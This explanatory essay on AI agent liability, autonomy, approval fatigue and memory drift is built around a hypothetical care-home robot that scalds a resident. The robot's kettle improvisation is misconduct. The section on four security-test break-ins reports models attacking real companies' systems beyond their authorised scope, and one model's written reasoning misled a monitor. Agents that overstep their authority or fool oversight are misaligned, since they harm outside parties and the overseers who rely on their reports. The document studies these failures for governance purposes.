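Suppose the robot prepares a bath at 50 degrees, and a resident with little feeling in her feet stays in it long enough to suffer serious burns. The log might reveal any of four causes:

- The thermometer read ten degrees low.
- The thermometer worked, but the model ignored the home's 40-degree limit.
- The home had removed the limit and the nurse's approvals to save time.
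- The taps could not supply water above 40 degrees. The resident complained that the bath was cool, so the robot boiled several kettles and poured them in.

Her lawyer could try three routes.

**Product liability** lets people harmed by a robot sue the companies that made it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that US law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. Liability is usually strict, so the maker pays for harm from a defect even if it was careful. In design cases, however, courts may ask whether a safer design was available, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful.

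The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the people it is intended for, so a robot sold for bathing frail people has to be safe for someone who can't feel heat. They must also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

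The resident still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. She is unlikely to understand the model, so the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker fails to comply, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Cheong and colleagues consider this mixture of strict liability and presumptions a useful pattern for AI.

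She can also sue the maker of a defective component, which may include the model developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer, which matters because most humanoids come from China. Unless national law removes this defence, the maker can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A maker might try this defence for the kettles, but it would be weak, since researchers have known for years that AI systems reach goals in ways their designers did not intend.

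Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing law can handle most such cases with targeted changes. The law already deals with uncertain causation in medical negligence, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The resident would then have an ordinary product liability claim if the model had never learned that "toasty" calls for extra care with someone who has lost feeling.

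**Negligence** depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and the likely defendant is the care home. Gabison and Xian describe two forms that apply when a principal delegates: careless selection of the agent and careless supervision. The resident's lawyer would ask whether the home checked how the robot performs with frail people, and why one worker was covering the whole building. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects care homes to keep bath water at or below 44°C at the tap, so a British home without suitable valves would struggle to defend itself whatever the robot did. If the home took sensible precautions and the robot did something nobody there could reasonably have expected, the resident's negligence claim would fail.

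Developers can be negligent too. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for judging developers' systems. Under this standard, the robot in the bath example should compare the water temperature with the limit before the resident gets in, tell staff if a reading looks doubtful, ask before it reaches for a kettle, and keep a log that investigators can use.

**Employer-style liability** would make the home pay for harm the robot causes, even if the home wasn't careless. The existing rule for employees is called vicarious liability. If a human assistant carelessly scalds a resident, the home is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the assistant well. The rule doesn't currently cover the robot, because it makes an employer answer for an employee's legal wrong, and a machine can't commit one. A legislature could create an equivalent rule for robots.

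An equivalent rule for AI agents would need a limit. An employer generally isn't liable when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao compares this to an AI agent that drifts away from anything its user authorised. It can be hard to tell when an agent has done so. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The man had authorised the outreach but not the spending, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

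Cheong and colleagues doubt that the employment test can work for AI, because courts developed it around human failings such as drunkenness and personal motives. But the robot's lack of personal motives arguably makes it an easier case. It boiled the kettles in a poor attempt to do its job, and courts would almost certainly find that a human assistant who did the same was acting within the scope of employment.

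Kolt identifies a more serious problem with applying agency law mechanically to AI. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has, so an operator could reduce its liability by supervising the robot less. An employer-style rule for robots would therefore have to hold the home liable whether or not anyone was supervising.

The table gives the likely strength of each claim. These are judgements about an imaginary case, and the details of national law could change them.

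| Cause | Product liability (maker) | Negligence (home) | Employer-style rule (home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty thermometer | Strong | Weak, if the home maintained it | Strong |
| Model ignored the limit | Strong | Depends on testing and supervision | Strong |
| Home removed the limit and approvals | Weak, unless the design made this too easy | Strong | Strong |
| Robot used kettles | Fairly strong | Uncertain, because the method was unusual | Strong, if it counts as part of the job |

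The employer-style rule is best for the resident because she can claim against the home without finding out which component failed. The home can then try to recover the money from the maker. Gabison and Xian set out the case for starting with the maker. Users often can't detect or repair a fault in an AI system, so the cost should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. That is right for the thermometer, but when the accident results from a decision to leave one person on duty all night, the manager who wrote the rota could have avoided it most cheaply.

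### The responsibility gap

The kettles also raise a problem that philosophers were discussing long before language models. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly take responsibility. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
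2. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the operator usually meets this condition. The maker can predict what the machine will do, and an operator who ignores the manual takes responsibility for the result.
3. A machine that learns can act on rules that no person wrote, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, no person has the necessary knowledge and control.
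5. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
6. Some harms therefore have nobody who is responsible for them.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. His argument is more or less valid, so critics have to reject a premise.

The easiest point to challenge is how much knowledge responsibility requires. The home's manager didn't foresee the kettles, but could foresee that a robot with access to a kitchen might do something dangerous with hot water. Guard dog owners don't know whom their dogs will bite, and nobody excuses them for that reason. Yao accepts that such general foresight can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties who all had it.

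Another reply is that the law often imposes liability without requiring control or blame, as in strict product liability and an employer's liability for its staff. Matthias's conclusion may then hold for moral responsibility while the resident still receives compensation.

In *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, Gervais and Nay (2026) extend this reply to intent. They argue that legal intent has never been a simple report on someone's mental state, since courts infer it from behaviour and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They call an AI agent a "phantom" because it acts in the world but the law doesn't recognise it as a subject of responsibility. They propose separating status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (whose conduct its actions count as). A court could then treat the robot's behaviour as intentional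 for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the maker or the home.

*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Jones Walker, lists the five factors that Gervais and Nay propose courts weigh. They are how far the system went beyond its instructions, whether it persisted through obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was working, including whether the people there were vulnerable. The kettle robot scores high on most of these. Lee and colleagues stress that the factors are not yet a recognised legal test. The factors are also more useful for deciding whether to treat the conduct as intentional than for dividing liability between the maker and the home.

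Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, give one reason to hold the maker responsible for harm. They define intentionality as a pattern of behaviour, with features such as purpose, foresight and commitment over time, and argue that it depends on how developers build the system. On this view, a company that designs a robot to keep pursuing a goal has chosen to sell something that behaves as if it had intentions.

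Legislators and tribunals have started to limit defendants' ability to escape responsibility by blaming an AI system. Lee and colleagues report that a California law signed in October 2025, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the law doesn't create strict liability. Lee and colleagues also cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal refused to let the airline treat its chatbot as a separate party responsible for what it had told a customer.

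These replies work well for compensation but less well for other things people want after an accident. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate blame from the duty to explain what happened and the duty to prevent harm. The resident's daughter can't learn from an insurer's cheque why a machine poured boiling water into her mother's bath. She might learn it from a log, if someone at the home has the job of reading it to her. Some of the blame may belong to nobody, as when a well-maintained lift fails.

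### Electronic persons

Another way to fill the gap would be to reject Matthias's fifth premise and make the robot itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics asking the European Commission to consider this. The resolution suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long run have the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. It also proposed compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea of electronic personality, and the Commission did not take it up. By October 2020 Parliament had changed its position, stating in a new resolution that AI systems have no legal personality.

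The best-known case for making artificial agents legal persons is *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). In it, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that the law could treat artificial agents much as it treats human agents, and that no philosophical objection rules out legal personhood for them. Companies are already legal persons, so the status is not limited to humans. Chopra and White thought the decision should depend on whether personhood would be useful.

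*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, traces this style of argument to the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who proposed in 1972 that trees and rivers could have legal rights. Stone, too, relied on the example of companies. The comparison leaves out a company's shareholders, who lose money when it pays damages, and its directors, whom a court can disqualify or imprison. A robot has neither unless somebody adds them.

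The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued most persistently against making machines legal persons. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), she and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that legislators could do so, but regard it as morally unnecessary and legally troublesome. People could use such machines to shield themselves from liability, and a machine that harmed someone might have no assets to pay compensation.

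The scalded resident shows why that objection is strong. If the robot were the only defendant, she would have a claim against a machine with no money to pay her. The law could require someone to fund or insure the robot, but it could just as easily require the home to carry insurance, without creating a new kind of legal person. Gervais and Nay similarly conclude that attributing an AI system's conduct to people and companies achieves the practical results that supporters want from personhood.

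Chopra and White's proposal still has some appeal for contracts, where it can be useful to know whether a machine had authority to make a deal, but it adds little in cases of physical injury.

### Whom people blame

Courts often rely on common sense to decide what counts as the cause of an accident, so it matters how ordinary people think about machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Everyone read a short story in which a person and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on questions including how far it had caused the loss and how much it was to blame.

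In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money. The system chose to do it by hacking. Participants rated the system higher than the user both for causing the loss (80 against 42) and for blame (78 against 45).

The next two experiments, with about 160 people each, varied who decided what and then swapped the roles. The average ratings for causing the loss were:

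| Story | AI system | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 62 | 82 |
| Human sets the goal, AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 |
| AI sets the goal and chooses to hack | 78 | 48 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 57 | 83 |
| AI sets the goal, human chooses to hack | 25 | 92 |

Participants rated the AI system higher when it chose the means, but choosing the goal as well made no significant difference. This fits a definition of "agent" based on who selects and carries out the action. Participants also held humans to a stricter standard, rating the human higher both when the human ordered the hacking and the AI system did it, and when the roles were reversed.

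The kettle case is most like the story in the table's second row, in which a person makes an innocent request and the machine picks a harmful way to fulfil it. Jurors with the same intuitions might treat the care home leniently. The comparison is loose, because stealing money is a crime while a scalding is usually an accident, and a care home owes its residents a duty that the user in the story did not have.

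The fourth experiment added the developer, which had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. Participants judged it highly responsible even though it was only distantly connected to the hacking. When it had skipped the tests, they rated its role in causing the loss about as highly as the AI system's. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the human user but hardly changed those of the AI system. Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence against a responsibility gap in people's intuitions, since participants still looked for a human to hold responsible even when the AI system had chosen the crime.

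In the last experiment, the story described the AI system as two parts, a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had set only the goal, the tool scored 78 for causing the loss and the model scored 69. The user's rating fell to 25, half of what it was when the story described a single system, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. A care home's lawyer would therefore have good reason to describe a robot to a jury as separate parts, such as a model, a harness and a set of motors.

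## Autonomy and self-directed tool use

Only the care-home robot's autonomy changes between its morning and night shifts. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving. It is separate from capability, which is how well the system does the work.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make. A strong model has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can use only a calculator has a lot if it does sums in the background all day without anyone checking. An inspector therefore can't tell from a high score on a test of ability how closely anyone will supervise the system.

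Developers don't make this choice alone, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the product. At the care home, the maker can build in an approval button, the manager can switch it off to save time, and the model can ask more or fewer questions.

### Grading autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. The best-known scale today is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both while the driver keeps watching. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver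 must take over when alerted. At level 4 it needs no driver within set conditions, and at level 5 it can drive itself anywhere.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt this scale for their autonomy scores. They argue that without grades, regulators would hold very different systems to the same standard, and so obstruct harmless ones or neglect dangerous ones.

The driving scale suits cars because driving is one task and taking over has a clear meaning. A care-home robot does dozens of jobs and has no equivalent of a steering wheel. Feng and colleagues instead grade a system by what it leaves for the user to do. They use "operator" to mean the person directing the work, which here would be a nurse rather than the company that runs the home.

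| Level | User's role | How the bath would go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The nurse plans the bath and calls on the robot for single jobs, such as fetching towels |
| 2 | Collaborator | Nurse and robot divide the work, and the nurse can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The robot leads, but asks how warm the water should be and changes its plan on request |
| 4 | Approver | The robot settles on 38 degrees itself, and asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
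| 5 | Observer | The robot does everything, and the nurse can read the log or press an emergency stop |

Another scale, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, names its levels after the AI system's role instead of the user's. In the version that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reprints, "AI as a consultant" is a system that waits for a person to call on it, whereas Feng and colleagues' consultant is a person whom a fairly independent system calls on. A regulation that mentioned "consultant level" would have to specify which scale it meant.

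Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, tools and surroundings. To find that level, testers would run the agent alone, then add human help step by step until it succeeded often enough. The resulting grade would depend on the agent's capability as well as its autonomy. A clumsy robot that nobody supervises could fail the first round and get a low autonomy grade, even though its lack of supervision should worry inspectors.

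### When new tools bring new uses

Tool governance relies on a product's intended purpose. The maker declares what the product is for, and inspectors judge whether it is safe for that use. The maker of a bath hoist, for example, states what weight it can lift, tests it at that weight and warns against other uses. This works as long as the product can't find other uses by itself.

A general-purpose model chooses among its tools as it works. One Google set-up gave a model a dozen commands for a robot arm. Those commands can form 248,832 (12⁵) different sequences of five, and running a bath takes many more than five commands. Most of these sequences would be pointless, but the maker can't test them all or know in advance which ones the model will pick.

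The list of tools can also grow after sale. In August 2026 Anthropic began sharing the Model Hardware Standard, a common format through which AI agents can operate laboratory instruments and other devices. Each device gets a file that lists what it can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. With that file, an agent can operate a device it has never seen before. In one trial, Anthropic's model Claude added a new function to a laser that was already in the lab. It nudged the laser, checked through a camera where the beam had gone, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

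Suppose a care home connected its hoists, kettles and door locks so that its robot could start using them that afternoon. The robot's maker would have tested it without a hoist, and the hoist's maker would have assumed that a trained carer would operate it. Feng and colleagues say that a new tool can invalidate an agent's autonomy certificate, so the developer would have to apply again. That is logical, but if the home added a device every month, the developer would be constantly reapplying.

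The maker could declare a wider purpose, such as "general assistance in care homes". That would cover almost anything, including the hoist and the kettles, and give testers very little to test against. Product rules remain useful for the individual devices, such as a tap that can't deliver water above 40 degrees.

### Scope of authority

Agent governance sets a different limit, the scope of authority, which is the set of actions that a system may take on someone's behalf. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* recommends treating autonomy and authority as adjustable settings. It would keep human approval for tasks with serious consequences, and avoid giving any single agent access to every critical system. For a robot on night duty, a home might write something like this:

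| | Without asking | Only with approval | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Run a bath at up to 40 degrees | Help a resident into it | Add water from anywhere but the taps |
| Money | Reorder soap, up to £20 a week | Buy anything else | Use a resident's bank card |
| Information | Read the notes of the resident it is helping | Send notes to her doctor | Delete notes |

A spending limit of this kind would have stopped the agent that committed its user to a 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos. The middle column is mainly for actions that are hard to undo. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have independently arrived at a similar arrangement, where the agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person has made a recorded decision. Amazon's version also lets the person change the details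 before the agent continues.

Deciding what a particular request authorises is harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. When a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a software project), it began deleting the shared copies, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

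Neither agent had to bypass a barrier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also observes that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the task. Anthropic's remedy is an automated check that treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, the robot that added boiling water to a lukewarm bath should have asked before using a kettle.

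Checking actions one at a time can still miss the danger because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, a robot may be allowed to boil a kettle for tea and to pour water into a bath. A check that approves each step separately would let the robot scald someone by pouring boiling water into their bath, unless the check also tracks how hot the bath is getting and whether anyone is in it.

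The people who write the rules are another weak point. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some participants wrote rules for an agent beforehand and others approved its actions as it worked. In the initial sample of 94 people, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval on the spot. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points, but the direction is fairly clear. Perhaps people find it hard to foresee what an agent will try. A night manager probably shouldn't have to draw up a table like the one above from scratch, and makers could supply a cautious one for the home to adjust.

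### One second per approval

On-the-spot approval did better in that experiment, but participants using it still approved 40% of the overreaching actions the agent proposed. They also had far more time to decide than they would have with a robot.

If a robot makes 300 decisions during the five minutes it needs to run a bath, a nurse who approves every decision without slowing it down has one second for each. If she takes five seconds instead, the approvals alone take 25 minutes, which is longer than she would need to run the bath herself. If she oversees twenty such robots without slowing them down, she has a twentieth of a second per decision.

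People also stop reading permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests. That could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless, so the company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and swapped one request in each for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six of the commands that the check missed, and the other 110 got past both.

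Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At one approval per second, the nurse would reach her fiftieth request within a minute.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "yes". Clearly dangerous commands are also easy for software to detect. When Anthropic tried an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which its agent had overreached, it missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

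Unclear approval requests make user review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The raw numbers that control a robot's gripper would be just as unhelpful to a nurse asked to approve its movement.

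More requests for human approval can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second leads to a worse outcome because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. This result comes from a model of human fatigue, not from watching real reviewers, but it fits what happened to Anthropic's testers.

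Asking the nurse fewer, larger questions would work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A nurse can read a plan for a bath in less than a minute and notice that it includes a kettle. She could then give separate approval only for the steps that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's study of agents in use, about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, 300 decisions would include two or three such steps, leaving her around two minutes for each. The share is probably higher for a robot handling hot water and frail people, but even ten such steps would leave her half a minute for each.

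*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds remedies that would be familiar to hospitals, such as rotating reviewers between tasks and barring anyone who gains from an approval from giving it. Under the second rule, a nurse who can't go home until the baths are done could not be the one who approves them.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of coding agents have already moved away from approving every step. Anthropic's autonomy study, which covered millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

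The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that improved capability was not the only cause, and that people were handing over work that existing models could already do.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, but the figures would look similar if people were paying less attention. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so part of the rise in interruptions may just replace refusals. About 91% of experienced users' turns ran without interruption, and the data can't show whether anyone was watching. Among Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 87% of tool calls on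 the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help only when the model detects that it is unsure.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company would benefit from such a policy, but the arithmetic of the 300 decisions also supports it. The policy is harder to apply to robots than to software. Programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it and often restore an earlier version if it is bad. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that a highly autonomous agent may hand back control only after a consequential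 action has begun or finished. A nurse who interrupts once the boiling water is in the bath is too late, and stopping a robot mid-movement can also be dangerous. Being able to interrupt is reasonable supervision when the robot is handling towels and soap, but steps that can injure someone still need approval beforehand.

### Four break-ins during tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's September assessment covers seven test runs by four models. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

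Anthropic had authorised an attack only on an invented target. But none of the instructions specified which systems were in scope, and the models interpreted the scope differently.

| Model | What it treated as true | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with nearly the same name as the target was part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered user records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database |
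| An internal research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby machines were other contestants' targets | Broke into outside systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside machines belonged to the exercise | Took over a machine and read someone's personal information |

Anthropic then replayed parts of the first three incidents with small changes. When asked, Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that the company was real, and in 75% of its answers it also said it had authority to access the company's system. When the researchers asked who had granted that authority, it conceded every time that nobody had. In unmodified replays, it acted against the real system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice on the system prohibiting access cut the rate to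 about 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading information. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

Mythos 5 is more worrying. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their conduct matches what people intend). It also said that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. By September, the company had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence piece by piece, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for about 1% of its actions.

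When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction can therefore become less effective even while it is still in the model's context. A written scope would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but Mythos 5 also needed something outside the model to enforce the scope.

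The false statement about internet access can't explain every case of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and it took unauthorised actions there.

Mythos 5's explanations also misled one of the monitors Anthropic uses to review its models' work afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A night manager reviewing a robot's log would be wise to check the robot's actions before reading its explanations.

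Newer models take severely harmful actions less often, but they still take them. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was fake, so the rates may not hold in the real world. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the original incidents independently.

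Two of the models had run out of legitimate things to do. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run and searched elsewhere between attempts. The internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. In replays, researchers told that model it could end an impossible task without penalty, and it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A robot's scope of authority should likewise include permission to fail, because a robot that may tell the resident the water won't get any hotter has less reason to put the kettles on.

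## Persistent memory and change after approval

When a home writes a robot's scope of authority, it bases it on the robot as it is that day. But the robot keeps taking notes, so by summer it may handle the same request differently, with the same permissions, because of something a resident said to it in spring.

### Where a robot keeps what it learns

Engineers give AI systems several kinds of memory. For governance, the main difference between them is how easily a person can read what has changed and undo it.

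| Kind of memory | In the bath example | How to undo a change |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | The request, the camera pictures and the home's rules, as the model reads them during the job | It disappears when the task ends |
| Written notes | "Likes her bath at 38 degrees" | Anyone can read the note and edit it |
| Searchable store | Months of conversations, from which the harness picks a few that seem relevant | Staff can delete entries, but can't easily predict which ones will come up |
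| Saved skills or code | A bath-filling routine that the robot wrote after a successful attempt | An engineer can test it or remove it |
| Changed model weights | The numbers inside the model, after further training on the home's baths | The maker can restore an older version, but can't pick out one lesson |

The last four are persistent memory, meaning that a system keeps them from one task to the next and uses them in later decisions. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a review posted in August, observes that notes are easier to inspect and reverse than changes to a model's weights. Saved skills are fairly easy to test one at a time, but they may behave unexpectedly in combination.

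A robot also has to update its memory as circumstances change. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) includes replacing stale information in its definition of a robot's memory. For example, a note that a resident can climb into the bath unaided becomes dangerous once she has broken her hip.

### From March to June

Suppose that one afternoon in March the robot asks the resident twice whether she takes milk in her tea. She says, "Don't keep checking. I can't bear waiting."

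1. The remark enters the model's current context. The robot pours the tea.
2. That night the harness asks the model to turn the day's events into notes. It writes "Dislikes waiting and repeated checks", and leaves out the tea.
3. In April and May the model tidies its notes every night. It merges this one with a complaint about the lift, and the result is "Prefers things done quickly".
4. In June she asks for a bath. The harness searches for notes about her and puts this one into the context, next to the home's 40-degree limit.
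5. The model makes a tool call to test the water. The call has two settings: "full" stirs the bath and measures in three places, while "quick" measures once. The model chooses "quick".
6. The thermometer reads 38 degrees at one end of the bath. Under the hot tap the water is at 46, and she has little feeling in her feet.

*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots*, a 2026 report from the robot maker Astribot, describes an assistant called Philia that stores people's preferences while separate software on each robot controls its movements. In a system built that way, a stored note doesn't move the robot's arm directly, but it can affect what the robot does by influencing which task and settings the assistant chooses. This can happen without any part failing or anyone changing the model.

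In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested something very like the fifth step, the one that sounds far-fetched. They gave eight models professional tasks along with irrelevant memories of the user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels. Memories of an impatient, thrifty or otherwise slanted personality moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

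Those are worst cases, because the researchers refined each scenario to produce as much drift as possible. When they swapped the memories between scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the task, one model kept 85% of the effect and another kept 41%. They also found that memory software often stores a remark as a general instruction without the context that explained it, as the harness did in the second step.

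### The robot that passed the test

Checks before sale assume that the product will not change after it is tested. The maker of this robot tested it in, say, January, with an empty or invented memory. The robot running the bath in June has three months of notes that no inspector has seen, and an identical robot delivered to another home on the same day has different notes. Recalls are harder too, because the maker can't tell from a serial number which robots have learned to rush.

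The August review doesn't establish how much behaviour drifts in this way. It has no data of its own and describes itself as a research draft. It also points out that most tests wipe an agent's memory between tasks, so they can't detect slow change. Several other studies have tried to measure the drift.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied memory that builds up through ordinary work, with no attacker. One of their simulated office assistants served a medical practice, where the risk was that it would answer one diabetic patient using another's records. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 requests, once with the memory and once without it. They counted a failure only if the assistant avoided it when it had no memory.

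Failures generally rose as memory grew. Designs that kept a lot and searched widely had failure rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent events stayed at about 10% to 20%. The researchers had picked requests that caused at least one design to fail in a pilot, so real rates would be lower, but failures also rose with memory on randomly chosen requests. Short memory looks safer except when the important fact is old, such as the numbness in the resident's feet that a nurse mentioned in the robot's first week.

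Agents can also learn unsafe habits from what has worked before. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save the strategies that helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. In another test, they gave a medical assistant a history in which soothing replies had earned good feedback. When a user then reported being shot, the assistant recommended deep breathing. That history was made up for the test, and the models date from 2025, but a care robot thanked for calming people down could still pick up the same habit.

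*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their own rules, memory procedures or skills. The rewritten assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%), while unchanged copies failed none, partly because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged copies would pass. Across all the tests tried during that search, the rewritten assistants failed 32% and the unchanged copies 24%. This eight-point gap is a better guide to the effect of rewriting, although those tests also came from a search for failures. Rewriting also raised the share of tasks the assistants completed from 36% to 47%, so makers have a good reason to allow it.

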